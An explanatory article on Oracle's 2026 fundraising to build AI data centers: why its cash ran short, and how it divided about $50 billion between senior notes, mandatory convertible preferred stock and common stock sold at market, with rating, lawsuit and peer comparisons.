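# How Oracle split its February 2026 $50 billion raise between debt and equity

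## Why Oracle needed outside money by January 2026

Oracle needed outside money because its spending on data centers during 2025 exceeded the cash its business brought in. The American software company first grew by selling databases and business applications, and it now also runs a large cloud business that rents out computing power from data centers. Much of the new demand comes from companies that develop artificial intelligence. The largest of these customers is OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. On 1 February 2026, Oracle said it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year to build data centers, about half by borrowing and half by issuing equity.

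Debt is money that a company borrows and must repay, with interest, on agreed dates. Bonds, also called notes, are debts that investors can trade with one another. Common stock is ownership in the company. Each share carries a vote and a claim on the profit left after the company has paid everyone else, and the company never has to repay the share's price. Preferred stock usually pays a fixed dividend, which comes after lenders' interest but before any payment to common shareholders. Common and preferred stock are both equity. When a company issues new shares, each existing share carries a smaller part of the ownership, votes and profit, which is called dilution.

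A credit rating is an agency's grade for how likely a borrower is to pay its debts. The main agencies are Moody's, S&P and Fitch. The lowest investment-grade ratings are BBB- from S&P and Fitch and Baa3 from Moody's. Debt rated below that is called high yield, or junk, and many funds and insurers hold little or none of it. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets (for Oracle, mainly data center equipment). A company with negative free cash flow has to draw on its savings, sell assets, borrow or issue stock.

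### Orders first, revenue later

Oracle's cash shortage came from a surge in orders. Its remaining performance obligations (RPO), the contracted revenue it had not yet earned, were $97.3 billion at the end of November 2024. A year later they were $523.3 billion, according to its quarterly report to the US securities regulator, *Form 10-Q* (2025), for the quarter to 30 November. By comparison, Oracle expected revenue of $67 billion in fiscal 2026, the year ending 31 May 2026.

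Most of the increase had come by 31 August 2025, when RPO was $455.3 billion, according to Oracle's *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the quarter ending that day. Much of it came from a five-year, $300 billion computing contract with OpenAI. Ehsan (2026) points out in *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk* that Oracle has never published OpenAI's share of the total. On 10 December, Oracle (2025) reported that RPO had grown by another $68 billion in the autumn, with new commitments from Meta, Nvidia and others.

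Contracts of this kind turn into revenue slowly. Oracle expected to earn about 10% of the $523.3 billion (roughly $52 billion) within twelve months, 30% (roughly $157 billion) in the two years after that, 35% (roughly $183 billion) in the following two years, and the remaining $131 billion or so from the sixth year onward. Oracle has to spend first, because it must fill a data center with chips and networking gear before customers can rent them. In the six months to November 2025, it spent $20.5 billion on capital expenditure, up from $6.3 billion a year earlier. It also raised its full-year plan from $35 billion to $50 billion, TechRadar reported.

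### The gap in figures

Oracle publishes its free cash flow over the latest four quarters. The first two rows below come from its November report. The last row sets the planned $50 billion against cash flow from the most recent twelve months and assumes that operations would bring in no more than before.

| Period | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four quarters to November 2024 | $20.3 billion | $10.7 billion | +$9.5 billion |
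| Four quarters to November 2025 | $22.3 billion | $35.5 billion | −$13.2 billion |
| Fiscal 2026 as planned | $22.3 billion | $50 billion | −$27.7 billion |

Operations brought in 10% more cash than a year earlier. Capital expenditure more than tripled.

Oracle was profitable throughout, with net income of $15.4 billion over the same four quarters in which it ran $13.2 billion short of cash. This was possible because accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years it is used. In the first half of fiscal 2026, Oracle paid $20.5 billion for long-lived assets but deducted only $3.1 billion from its profit for depreciation, the share of such costs charged to each period. The rest will reduce later profits. Oracle's net income also included a one-time gain of $2.7 billion from selling its stake in the chip designer Ampere.

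On a rough projection from the end of November 2025, Oracle would use up its cash and marketable securities by about the end of its fiscal year in May 2026. It had spent $20.5 billion of the $50 billion it planned to spend that year, which left $29.5 billion for the remaining six months. Operations had brought in $12.1 billion in the same six months a year earlier. At that rate Oracle would fall $17.4 billion short, and dividends at the pace of the first half would take another $2.8 billion, for a total of $20.2 billion. It held $19.8 billion in cash and marketable securities, and it also had $8.1 billion of debt due within twelve months. The projection is rough because cash from operations varies widely from quarter to quarter (it was $8.1 billion in the summer and about $2.1 billion in the autumn). Most of the $19.8 billion had come recently from a bond sale in September and from the Ampere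 stake, which brought in $4.3 billion.

Oracle's managers argued that the new orders would soon bring in revenue. On the December call (*ORCL Q2 2026 Earnings Call*), they said that most of the autumn's bookings could use capacity that was nearly ready, and would add $4 billion to revenue in fiscal 2027. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research was less impressed, noting that $2 billion of extra cloud revenue had produced only about half a billion dollars of extra operating income (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Even the $4 billion that managers expected was small next to a $15 billion increase in capital expenditure in fiscal 2026.

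### The debt Oracle already had

Unlike most of the companies building AI data centers, Oracle entered the boom with heavy debts. During the 2010s it had borrowed to buy other companies and its own shares, as IFR's *US$50bn funding blitz shows Oracle's market access* (2026) recounts. Its debt rose from $92.6 billion on 31 May 2025 to $108.1 billion on 30 November, when its stockholders' equity (assets minus liabilities) was $30.5 billion. Interest was by then costing it more than $1 billion a quarter.

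Nearly all of that increase came from one sale on 24 September 2025, when Oracle sold $18 billion of senior unsecured notes. These are bonds backed by the company's general promise to pay, not by particular assets, and their holders rank ahead of preferred and common stockholders. Oracle's *Final Pricing Term Sheet* (2025) lists the terms of the sale's six parts. The spread in the last column is the extra yield over a US Treasury bond of similar maturity, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

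| Due | Amount | Interest rate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $3.0 billion | 4.450% | 75 |
| 2032 | $3.0 billion | 4.800% | 90 |
| 2035 | $4.0 billion | 5.200% | 105 |
| 2045 | $2.5 billion | 5.875% | 115 |
| 2055 | $3.5 billion | 5.950% | 125 |
| 2065 | $2.0 billion | 6.100% | 137 |

Together the notes cost Oracle about $963 million a year in interest. Moody's rated them Baa2, and S&P and Fitch rated them BBB. Both ratings are the second-lowest step of investment grade, so a two-step cut would make Oracle's bonds junk. Moody's and S&P also had a negative outlook on their ratings, meaning they thought a cut was more likely than a rise.

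### Rent and developers' loans

Oracle's own borrowing pays for only part of the buildout. For many of the new sites, a developer borrows money to build the data center, and Oracle commits to a long lease. The lenders count on Oracle's rent for repayment. CRN Asia's *Oracle Q2 earnings* reported from the December call that Oracle incurs no expense for a large data center until the site is operating.

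By the end of 2025, Oracle had committed to $248 billion of leases that had not yet begun, almost all for data centers and cloud capacity. They were due to start between the winter of 2025–26 and fiscal 2028 and run for fifteen to nineteen years. Under accounting rules, a lease goes onto the balance sheet only when it starts, so none of this sum appeared among Oracle's liabilities. Oracle disclosed the figure in the footnotes of its full quarterly report, a day after its results and call with analysts (Bryant, 2025, *Oracle's $248 Billion Rent is Next AI 'Bombshell'*). Three months earlier, the equivalent figure had been about $100 billion, according to *Oracle Lease Commits*, a note by the credit research firm CreditSights.

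Spread evenly over seventeen years, $248 billion comes to about $14.6 billion a year, or roughly two-thirds of the cash Oracle's operations produced in the year to November 2025. The data centers should be bringing in revenue by the time Oracle pays for them, so the comparison overstates the burden if customers stay. But OpenAI's contract runs for five years and the leases for at least fifteen, and Oracle would still owe the rent if a large customer left or could not pay.

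In the autumn of 2025, banks arranged $38 billion of loans to developers of data centers in Texas and Wisconsin that would serve the OpenAI contract. Oracle bears the obligation through its rent. Some accounts describe these as loans to Oracle, but its balance sheet suggests otherwise. Oracle's debt rose by $16.8 billion between August and November, slightly less than the $18 billion of notes it issued in September, and the company reported no other significant change in its borrowing arrangements.

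The $50 billion that Oracle set out to raise in 2026 was for its own spending and did not include the leases or the developers' loans. But those loans compete for the same investors. By early February, IFR reported, banks were struggling to pass the $38 billion on to other lenders, and holders of both bonds and loans had grown wary of taking on more Oracle risk.

### Falling prices and a promise about the rating

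The September notes lost value soon after the sale. A bond pays a fixed rate of interest, so its price falls when investors see the borrower as riskier and ask for a higher yield. The notes rallied in the first week of February 2026, after Oracle had announced its plan, but their buyers still had paper losses of more than $1 billion, about 6% of what they had paid.

Shareholders fared much worse. Oracle's stock had reached a record in September 2025, when the market briefly valued the company at almost $1 trillion. By early February it had dropped 60%. On 11 December, the day after Oracle reported its results and raised its spending plan, the shares had their worst day in almost eleven months, according to Fortune (2025). Investors in both markets worried that Oracle was taking on large fixed costs for customers who would pay only over many years, if they could pay at all.

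Oracle tried to answer that concern on the December call. Doug Kehring, its principal financial officer, told analysts that the company was "committed to maintaining our investment-grade debt rating". According to IFR, Oracle had never before had a formal debt policy. Kehring also said Oracle could borrow less if customers brought their own chips to its data centers. Some suppliers might also lease chips to Oracle instead of selling them, which would let it pay for them at about the time its customers paid. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, said the company expected to raise less, perhaps substantially less, than the $100 billion or more that some analysts expected for the buildout.

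These arrangements could reduce future spending, but they did little about the $29.5 billion that Oracle still planned to spend by May. Borrowing all of it would have been simplest, but Oracle had promised to keep its investment-grade rating. Two agencies were already leaning toward a downgrade, so Oracle could not borrow that much and be confident of staying above junk for long. It announced the half-equity plan less than eight weeks later.

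### The bondholders' lawsuit

On 14 January 2026 the Ohio Carpenters' Pension Plan filed a proposed class action on behalf of itself and everyone else who had bought the September notes. It filed the suit in New York State Supreme Court, a trial court. The defendants are Oracle, its chairman Larry Ellison, its former chief executive Safra Catz, its chief accounting officer Maria Smith and the sixteen banks that underwrote the sale.

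The complaint turns largely on one word. Oracle's offering documents warned that it "may" take on more debt. The bondholders argue that this was misleading because Oracle was already planning to do so. In their account Oracle sold the notes about two weeks after it signed the OpenAI contract, and the $38 billion of data center loans followed about seven weeks after the sale. The notes then began to trade at yields typical of lower-rated companies, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported from the complaint. The bondholders also say that the documents hid how heavily Oracle depended on OpenAI, to which they attribute about $300 billion of the $455.3 billion of RPO in August 2025. (Their dates are hard to reconcile. A contract signed two weeks before the sale would have come too late for the August total, so either Oracle signed earlier or OpenAI's share of that total was smaller.)

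They sued under the Securities Act of 1933, which generally requires them to show only that the offering documents contained a material misstatement or omission. Unlike in a fraud case, they do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

On 2 December 2026, Justice Andrew Borrok refused Oracle's request to dismiss the case. The ruling does not settle whether Oracle misled anyone, because at this stage a judge asks only whether the facts as the plaintiffs describe them would amount to a valid claim. In discussing OpenAI, Borrok reportedly wrote that Oracle "could not speak a half-truth" by crediting the jump in RPO to "certain significant cloud contracts" without more detail. The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over documents, and Ehsan expects that it could make terms of the OpenAI contract public.

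In its defense, Oracle can point out that the $38 billion does not appear to be its own borrowing, and that it had already disclosed about $100 billion of coming leases in the footnotes of its September accounts. The bondholders can reply that buyers of forty-year notes care about everything Oracle will have to pay, however it is accounted for, and that the lease figure more than doubled within a quarter of the sale.

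At the start of July, a Michigan pension fund for police officers and firefighters filed a separate suit in a Tennessee state court over the $25 billion of notes that Oracle sold in February 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported. It too accuses Oracle of concealing how much of its RPO depended on OpenAI.

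## The plan of 1 February 2026 and the reasons for issuing equity

In a press release on Sunday, 1 February 2026, Oracle said it expected to raise $45 billion to $50 billion during the calendar year, before fees, to build data center capacity that customers had already contracted for (Oracle, 2026). It named AMD, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, TikTok and xAI among those customers.

Oracle planned to raise about half of the money by issuing equity. It would begin with mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend for about three years and then must convert into common shares. This stock would make up a "modest portion" of the equity. The rest would come from an at-the-market (ATM) program of up to $20 billion, in which banks sell new common shares into ordinary trading at current prices when the company tells them to. The other half of the money would come from a single sale of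 senior unsecured notes early in the year.

### How the parts add up

Oracle did not give separate sizes for the notes and the preferred stock on 1 February. It set both sizes within days. Freshfields (2026), the law firm that advised Oracle, listed $25 billion of notes and $5 billion of preferred stock alongside the ATM program.

| Part of the plan | Top of the range | Bottom of the range |
|---|---|---|
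| Senior unsecured notes | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| Mandatory convertible preferred stock | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Common stock through the ATM program | $20 billion | $15 billion |
| Total | $50 billion | $45 billion |
| Equity as a share of the total | 50% | 44% |

The $15 billion in the last column is an inference. Once Oracle had sold the notes and the preferred stock, only the amount raised through the ATM program could still vary, so a total of $45 billion would mean about $15 billion of common stock.

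IFR's *Oracle takes bottom-up approach to funding 2026 capex* (2026) matched the $50 billion to Oracle's planned capital expenditure of the same size. But that plan was for the fiscal year ending in May, and Oracle had already spent $20.5 billion of it by the end of November. Analysts' forecasts of free cash flow are a better guide to what the raise could cover. According to LSEG data cited by IFR, analysts expected negative free cash flow of $23.6 billion in fiscal 2026 and $21.4 billion in fiscal 2027. About $10.3 billion of that shortfall had already occurred by the end of November, leaving $34.7 billion. Dividends at the recent pace would add $8.4 billion over the eighteen months to May 2027, and Oracle also had $8.1 billion of debt due within a year. These needs total about $51 billion, so the raise would have covered them until roughly the middle of 2027 without drawing on Oracle's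 savings, if the forecasts held.

### The statement about further bonds

Bond investors paid most attention to Oracle's statement that, after the coming sale, it "does not expect to issue additional bonds" in 2026. IFR described this as a promise, but Oracle had worded it as an expectation, and it did not cover bank loans or data center leases.

The press release ended with a safe harbor statement, which US companies attach to forecasts to limit their liability if the forecasts turn out wrong. Oracle warned that its funding needs, ratings and securities sales might differ materially from what it expected. It said customers might change the timing of their purchases or be unable to pay, construction might run late, and new business opportunities could cause it to "reevaluate its near-term capital needs". It accepted no duty to update its forecasts except where the law required it.

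In March, Oracle repeated that it expected to sell no more bonds that year. It said most of the large AI contracts it had signed over the winter would need no extra fundraising, because customers would either pay for the chips in advance or supply their own. But its spending plans grew. By August, Oracle expected capital expenditure of up to $95 billion in fiscal 2027 and repayments from customers of up to $25 billion, according to Ranganathan's *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*. The difference is $70 billion, compared with the $62 billion analysts had forecast in February. Oracle returned to the bond market in November.

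### What the rating agencies count

Oracle said it had mixed debt and equity to "maintain a solid investment-grade balance sheet". That week all three agencies left Oracle's ratings unchanged at Baa2 from Moody's and BBB from S&P, both with negative outlooks, and BBB from Fitch with a stable outlook.

One of the main figures behind such ratings is leverage, a company's debt divided by its yearly EBITDA. EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) is a rough measure of what the business earns before it pays lenders and the tax authorities. Amortization is the equivalent of depreciation for assets such as patents. A company with leverage of 4 owes four years' worth of EBITDA.

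Analysts adjust both numbers, so the same company can have several different ratios. Some subtract the company's cash from its debt. Some add leases to the debt, reasoning that rent is as binding as interest. CreditSights put Oracle's leverage at 2.8 in late 2025, after subtracting cash. Based on Oracle's reported debt, it was about 4.3 at the end of May 2026, while S&P's estimate for that month was 3.6. Moody's wrote in February that leverage could temporarily approach 5. An agency's limit therefore applies only to leverage as that agency measures it. In February, Fitch said it would consider a downgrade or a negative outlook if leverage stayed above 3.5, or above 4 with rents included.

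New common stock adds nothing to this debt. Preferred stock is harder to classify because it resembles both debt and common stock. Agencies give such hybrids equity credit, which means they count a percentage of the amount as equity and the rest as debt. The percentage depends on whether the company can defer payments, how long it keeps the money, and who would bear the losses if it failed. Many hybrids get 50%. Mandatory convertibles generally get more, often 100%, because their holders are due to receive common shares instead of their money back. Oracle's $5 billion would add nothing to its debt at full credit and $2.5 billion at half credit.

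### All debt compared with half equity

The comparison below assumes Oracle had borrowed the whole $50 billion at 5.35%, the average interest rate on the notes it sold in September 2025. For debt at the end of May 2026, it uses Ranganathan's figure of $129.5 billion, which already includes the $25 billion of notes from February. If that debt is 4.3 times EBITDA, EBITDA is about $30.1 billion.

| | $50 billion of debt | $25 billion of debt, $25 billion of equity |
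|---|---|---|
| Yearly interest on the new debt | $2.68 billion | $1.34 billion |
| Yearly dividend on the preferred stock, at 6.5% | None | $0.33 billion |
| Total debt, May 2026 | $154.5 billion | $129.5 billion |
| Debt divided by EBITDA | 5.1 | 4.3 |

If the agencies counted only half of the preferred stock as equity, the last figure would be 4.4 instead of 4.3, so their treatment of it makes little difference.

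The split halves the interest bill, but dividends and a smaller tax deduction offset part of the saving. Selling $20 billion of common stock at $160.06, the closing price on 2 February, would create about 125 million shares. At $2 a share, annual dividends on them would be $250 million. Oracle can also deduct interest from its taxable profit, but not dividends. At the federal tax rate of 21%, the half-and-half plan saves a little under $0.5 billion a year, or about 2% of the $25 billion of new equity. Existing shareholders also give up part of all future profit.

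The effect on leverage is a stronger reason. In August, S&P's analyst Andrew Chang expected Oracle's debt to peak at 4.4 times EBITDA over the next two fiscal years, and said that S&P could cut the rating again if the ratio stayed above 4.5. S&P had already lowered Oracle to BBB-, so another cut would have meant junk. Even if EBITDA had risen by half to $45 billion, another $25 billion of debt would have raised the ratio by more than 0.5, to about 5. On S&P's forecast, then, the equity kept Oracle's leverage below the level at which the company could lose its investment-grade rating.

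Shareholders had their own reasons to avoid junk status. Ranganathan found that Oracle's rating directly affected the interest on a $10 billion credit line and the funding of some large projects, such as a Michigan data center with $14 billion of debt. Oracle told investors that a downgrade could worsen the terms of its leases. Oracle had about $130 billion of debt, so as it replaced old bonds that came due, each extra percentage point of interest would eventually cost it $1.3 billion a year, more than twice the yearly saving from the split.

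### Why companies usually sell stock last

Financial economists have long regarded issuing new stock as a company's last choice of ways to raise money. Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf gave the standard explanation in *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have* (1984). Managers know more than investors about what the company is worth, and investors know this.

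Suppose a company's existing business is worth either $200 million or $100 million, and only its managers know which. It needs $100 million for a project that will be worth $110 million. Investors who think the two values equally likely expect the company to be worth $260 million with the project, so they ask for 38% of the shares in return for their $100 million. If the business is really worth $200 million, the old shareholders end up with 62% of $310 million, or about $191 million, which is less than the $200 million they would have had without the project. Managers who act for them will therefore pass it up, while managers of the $100 million business will sell stock. Investors can work this out, so they take a stock sale as a sign that the company is worth less than they thought, and the share price drops when the company announces it.

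Borrowing avoids most of the problem, because the value of a safe loan hardly depends on which kind of company took it out. Companies should therefore follow what economists call the pecking order, using their own cash first, then borrowing, and selling stock only when further debt would be too risky.

Oracle followed that order fairly closely. It spent the cash from its operations, sold $18 billion of notes in September, and turned to stock when two rating agencies were already leaning toward a downgrade. Its share price also fell 2.5% on the Monday after the announcement, according to Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up*. By Friday it had fallen another 14.7% from Monday's close, to $136.48.

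The new shares alone cannot explain so large a fall. Oracle was worth roughly $470 billion at Monday's close and lost almost $70 billion of that by the end of the week. Even if it had given away $25 billion of stock, its shareholders would have lost only $25 billion. Investors must have lowered their view of the business itself, as Myers and Majluf would expect after a stock sale. But they also had other reasons to do so. Over the same weekend, The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might back away from a plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, Oracle's largest customer. Later in the week, Alphabet and Amazon announced very large increases in spending, which may have added to worries about an AI bubble.

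The timing also suggests that Oracle more likely issued equity because it had run out of room to borrow than because its managers thought the stock was overpriced. In September 2025, when the market valued Oracle at almost $1 trillion, $25 billion of equity would have equaled about 2.5% of the company, but Oracle sold bonds that month. By February, the same amount equaled more than 5%.

### Whether lenders gained at shareholders' expense

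In *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1977), Myers pointed out that when shareholders put new equity into a company that might default, part of the benefit goes to its lenders, because their loans become safer. This is known as debt overhang.

Suppose a company owes $100 million, and its assets will be worth either $120 million or $60 million, with equal odds. The lenders will get $100 million or $60 million, so their loans are worth $80 million. The shareholders will get $20 million or nothing, so their shares are worth $10 million. If the shareholders put in another $30 million for a project that is certain to return $33 million, the assets will be worth $153 million or $93 million. The loans will then be worth $96.5 million and the shares $26.5 million. The project makes a profit of $3 million, but the lenders gain $16.5 million, so the shareholders would lose $13.5 million by paying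 for it and would refuse.

If debt overhang mattered at Oracle, its bonds should have risen and its shares fallen when it announced that it would issue equity. All six parts of its September bond sale rose in price that week, IFR reported, while the shares dropped to a nine-month low.

The amounts fit the debt overhang explanation much less well. Oracle had $108.1 billion of debt before the February sale. A 6% gain on all of it, about what buyers of the September notes would still have needed to recover their losses, would have been worth $6.5 billion, less than a tenth of what shareholders lost in the week. A large transfer to bondholders was unlikely because Oracle's stock was still worth several times its debt and shareholders would bear the first losses. Debt overhang is a serious problem mainly for companies much closer to default.

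Oracle announced together that it would sell stock, which made its debt safer, and that it expected to sell no more bonds in 2026, which limited the supply. A portfolio manager told IFR that there was "so much Oracle paper around" that its bonds might trade below what the company's finances justified. The limit on supply would have raised bond prices even if the stock sale had not made the debt safer, so the rally is only weak evidence of debt overhang.

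### A prudent step or a concession

Many analysts thought Oracle had acted sensibly. Bank of America thought the plan had dealt with Oracle's main risk for the year, though stock investors were not persuaded (Lichtenberg and Roytburg, 2026, *Oracle defused ‘the key risk going into 2026,’ BofA argues*). The price of Oracle's credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, had been rising, and Siti Panigrahi of the bank Mizuho expected the equity to ease that pressure (Bisnow, *Oracle Aims To Calm Investor Fears With $50B AI Funding Plan*). Fitch's analyst Rahul Bhojwani saw the fundraising as a consequence of contracts that Oracle had already signed and had to fulfill (The DESK, 2026, *Investor Demand*).

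IFR was less flattering, calling the equity "a major concession" to investors worried about Oracle's debts. It wrote that Oracle was the first of the hyperscalers (companies with very large cloud data centers) "to blink". One portfolio manager who liked the plan took a similar view, calling the stock sale "a huge positive" because it meant Oracle knew it could not rely on investment-grade lenders for everything. A senior banker who worked on the financing said that investors had previously expected Oracle to use only debt.

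Oracle chose to issue equity while lenders were still willing to lend to it. A hedge fund manager who bought the preferred stock recalled that Oracle's management had already ruled out paying for 2026 entirely with debt and its own cash, without saying what else it would use. Investors placed more than $125 billion of orders for the $25 billion of notes, and bankers told IFR that Oracle could also have sold more of the preferred stock.

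Oracle might not have been able to borrow all $50 billion on similar terms, because buyers placed those orders knowing that $25 billion of equity would rank behind their notes and that Oracle expected to sell no more bonds that year. IFR reported that the equity had helped Oracle get better terms on the notes. Oracle chose the mix within limits that lenders and rating agencies had largely set. Even when S&P cut Oracle's rating in July, it cited the preferred stock as evidence that Oracle was firmly committed to investment grade, PPC Land reported.

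### How the other large cloud companies paid

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were spending far more than Oracle, but each owed less than one year's EBITDA. In February, Amazon planned capital expenditure of $200 billion for 2026, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion. They could cover much of this with cash from their businesses. Microsoft's operations brought in about $136 billion in the fiscal year to June 2025, roughly twice the $65 billion it spent on property and equipment. All four could also borrow far more than Oracle before risking a downgrade.

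Alphabet, Google's parent, nevertheless announced an $80 billion equity plan on 1 June, four months after Oracle's. It had generated $174 billion of cash from operations in the year to March and borrowed more than $85 billion over the previous year, but it expected capital expenditure of $180 billion to $190 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027 (Alphabet, 2026). Like Oracle's, the plan included mandatory convertible preferred stock and an ATM program. It also included an ordinary public share sale and a $10 billion sale of stock to Berkshire Hathaway. Alphabet increased the public offerings when it priced them, selling $18 billion of stock and $16.75 billion of preferred stock with a 6.25% dividend (Alphabet, 2026). After banks used their options to buy more, the total reached $90 billion, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings*.

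Alphabet now planned to raise about $30 billion of this by selling new shares through the ATM program, to recover the cash it spends on taxes when employees' stock awards vest. It holds back some of the vesting shares and pays the income tax on the awards in cash. Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* called this an administrative change and argued that the figure relevant to investors was $50 billion, not $80 billion. But the larger figure is at least as useful for a comparison with Oracle, because the sales would still add new shares and leave Alphabet with $30 billion that it would otherwise have paid out.

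Meta followed on 26 October, launching $22.5 billion of common stock and $12.5 billion of mandatory convertible preferred stock and planning an ATM program of up to $60 billion from early 2027, according to Morningstar's *Meta Plans $35 Billion Stock Offering to Power AI Buildout* (2026). Its finances were much stronger than Oracle's. Reuters' *Meta launches US$35B stock offering to fund AI expansion* (2026) reported that at the end of September Meta had $82.45 billion in cash and securities, slightly more than its long-term debt, but had also committed itself to about $825 billion of future spending. It was already sharing some construction costs with outside investors through joint ventures with the investment firm Blue Owl in Louisiana and with BlackRock in Texas, according to Deutscher's *Meta to sell up to $95B in stock to finance AI infrastructure* (2026).

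Meta increased its common stock sale to $25 billion, at $625 a share, and arranged it as a forward sale. In a forward sale, banks borrow existing shares and sell them to investors immediately. The company delivers new shares to the banks later and receives its money then. Meta is due to do this by 19 November 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026). This arrangement largely protected Meta from a fall in its share price before it needed the cash. Oracle's ATM program gave it no such protection, because each sale takes place at that day's price.

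Amazon relied more on debt. In July it set out to sell at least $25 billion of bonds, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Amazon to raise at least $25 billion for AI infrastructure*. On 1 December it priced $13 billion of convertible notes, which pay only 0.75% interest and which holders can exchange for stock. The exchange is worthwhile only if Amazon's shares rise about 30%, to more than $341.23, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Prices $13 Billion of 0.75% Convertible Senior Notes Due 2030* (2026). Otherwise Amazon must repay the notes in January 2030. Oracle's preferred stock, by contrast, turns into common shares regardless of the share price.

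The need to protect a rating near junk explains Oracle's decision much better than it explains Alphabet's or Meta's. Alphabet and Meta could have borrowed a good deal more first, so a strict pecking order does not describe them well. Alphabet presented its stock sale as a way to invest while keeping its balance sheet healthy. Buyers did not obviously treat the sale as a warning, since the public paid about 1% more for Class A shares than Berkshire had agreed to pay. Alphabet's $90 billion was also about half of a year's operating cash flow, while Oracle's planned $25 billion was more than a full year's.

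## The $25 billion of bonds sold on 2 February

Oracle sold all the notes in its plan on Monday, 2 February 2026, the day after it announced the fundraising. The $25 billion sale consisted of eight series of senior unsecured notes, the first due in 2029 and the last in 2066. No company had sold more bonds at once that year, according to Bloomberg's *Global Bond Sales Reach $1 Trillion at Their Fastest Pace Ever* (2026). Investors placed a record amount of orders, but Oracle still paid a much higher spread than in September.

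### What Oracle agreed to pay

Seven of the series pay a fixed interest rate, called the coupon, ranging from 4.550% on notes due in 2029 to 6.850% on the notes due in 2066. Someone who holds $1,000 of the 2066 notes receives $68.50 a year for forty years and then gets the $1,000 back. The eighth series, $500 million of notes due in 2029, pays a floating rate that rises and falls with short-term market rates.

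Investors compare bonds by yield, the annual return they would earn by buying at the current price and holding to maturity. On the day of the sale, ten-year US Treasury bonds yielded 4.279%. Oracle's ten-year notes yielded 5.729%, a spread of 145 basis points, or 1.45 percentage points. The spread pays buyers mainly for the risk that Oracle will default, and it costs Oracle $14.5 million a year on every $1 billion of these notes.

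The table compares the February sale with the one in September 2025.

| | September 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount sold | $18 billion | $25 billion |
| Maturities | 2030 to 2065 | 2029 to 2066 |
| Spread on the ten-year notes | 105 basis points | 145 basis points |
| Spread on the forty-year notes | 137 basis points | 195 basis points |
| Coupon on the forty-year notes | 6.100% | 6.850% |
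| Average coupon on fixed-rate notes | 5.35% | About 5.8% |
| Yearly interest on fixed-rate notes | $0.96 billion | About $1.43 billion |

The $24.5 billion of fixed-rate notes added about $360 million a quarter to an interest bill that already exceeded $1 billion. At the average rate of the September sale, they would have cost about $1.31 billion a year, roughly $120 million less. Most of the difference came from investors' view of Oracle rather than the general level of interest rates. The yield on its ten-year notes rose by about half a percentage point between the two sales, and the wider spread accounted for 0.4 points of that.

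Oracle had announced the fundraising as a way to build data centers, but its filing for the notes allowed it to use the money more widely. A narrower clause would have protected buyers only a little, because Oracle could have spent the new money on chips, for example, and used cash from its operations to repay old debt. The notes are also unsecured, so repayment depends on the whole company, whatever Oracle buys with the money.

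### Why a company borrows for forty years

Oracle has to repay roughly $15 billion of the notes by 2036 and $10 billion after that, an estimate based on their average coupon of 5.8%. If the fixed-rate notes due by 2036 pay about 5.25% on average and the later ones about 6.7%, close to the pattern in September, then the later notes must make up about 40% of the total. The comparable share in September was 44%.

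Long loans look like a poor match for what Oracle was buying. A common rule in corporate finance is to repay a loan within the life of the asset it pays for, and AI chips are likely to be obsolete decades before the forty-year notes mature in 2066. The data center leases will also end long before then, and the customer contracts will end even sooner. Holders of the forty-year notes are therefore relying on businesses that Oracle has yet to build, which helps explain why they received a larger spread than buyers of the ten-year notes.

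Long notes mainly give Oracle time. A company usually repays a large bond by selling a new one rather than out of that year's cash, and if investors have lost confidence by then, it may have to pay a very high rate or may find no buyers. Oracle's free cash flow was negative, so it had good reason to avoid repayments in the next few years. Long notes also fix the interest rate, which protects Oracle if rates rise or its credit rating falls.

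Selling several maturities also brings in more buyers. Life insurers and pension funds owe money decades from now and want bonds that pay out over a similar period, while other funds hold only short bonds. Oracle would probably have had to offer a higher yield to sell all $25 billion to one of these groups.

Oracle paid about 1.1 percentage points a year more on the forty-year notes than on the ten-year notes. If it had sold the $10 billion of notes maturing in more than ten years as ten-year notes, at the same 5.729% as the other ten-year notes, it would have saved about $100 million a year but would have had to repay or replace all $25 billion by 2036.

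### The record order book

In a large bond sale, the company's banks first suggest a yield, known as initial price talk, and collect orders in a list called the order book. If orders are plentiful, the banks lower the yield, and some investors then reduce or withdraw their orders. The banks then set the final terms and divide the bonds among the remaining investors.

Published figures for Oracle's order book differ slightly, possibly because order books change throughout the day. IFR reported more than $125 billion. *Oracle US$25bil bond frenzy helps ease fears* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in The Star, reported as much as $126 billion. *Oracle clears the supply cloud with record demand* (2026), by the fund manager TwentyFour Asset Management, put the peak at around $129 billion. All three figures equal or exceed the previous record of $125 billion, which Meta received for a $30 billion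 bond sale in October 2025.

Oracle's banks used this demand to lower the yield. They first offered about 225 basis points over Treasuries on the forty-year notes and ended at 195. TwentyFour Asset Management reported a reduction of about 30 basis points across the other maturities too. On $24.5 billion of notes, that lowers interest by about $74 million a year. Not all of this was a real saving, because banks usually start with a generous yield to attract orders and expect to lower it.

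The orders greatly overstate how much investors wanted to own. Investors often ask for more than they want because they know the banks will cut back orders in a popular sale. A fund that wants $20 million of notes and expects to receive a fifth of its order will ask for $100 million. If every investor did this, $125 billion of orders would represent only $25 billion of demand, the amount on sale. Placing an order also costs nothing, and an investor can usually withdraw it until the banks set the final terms.

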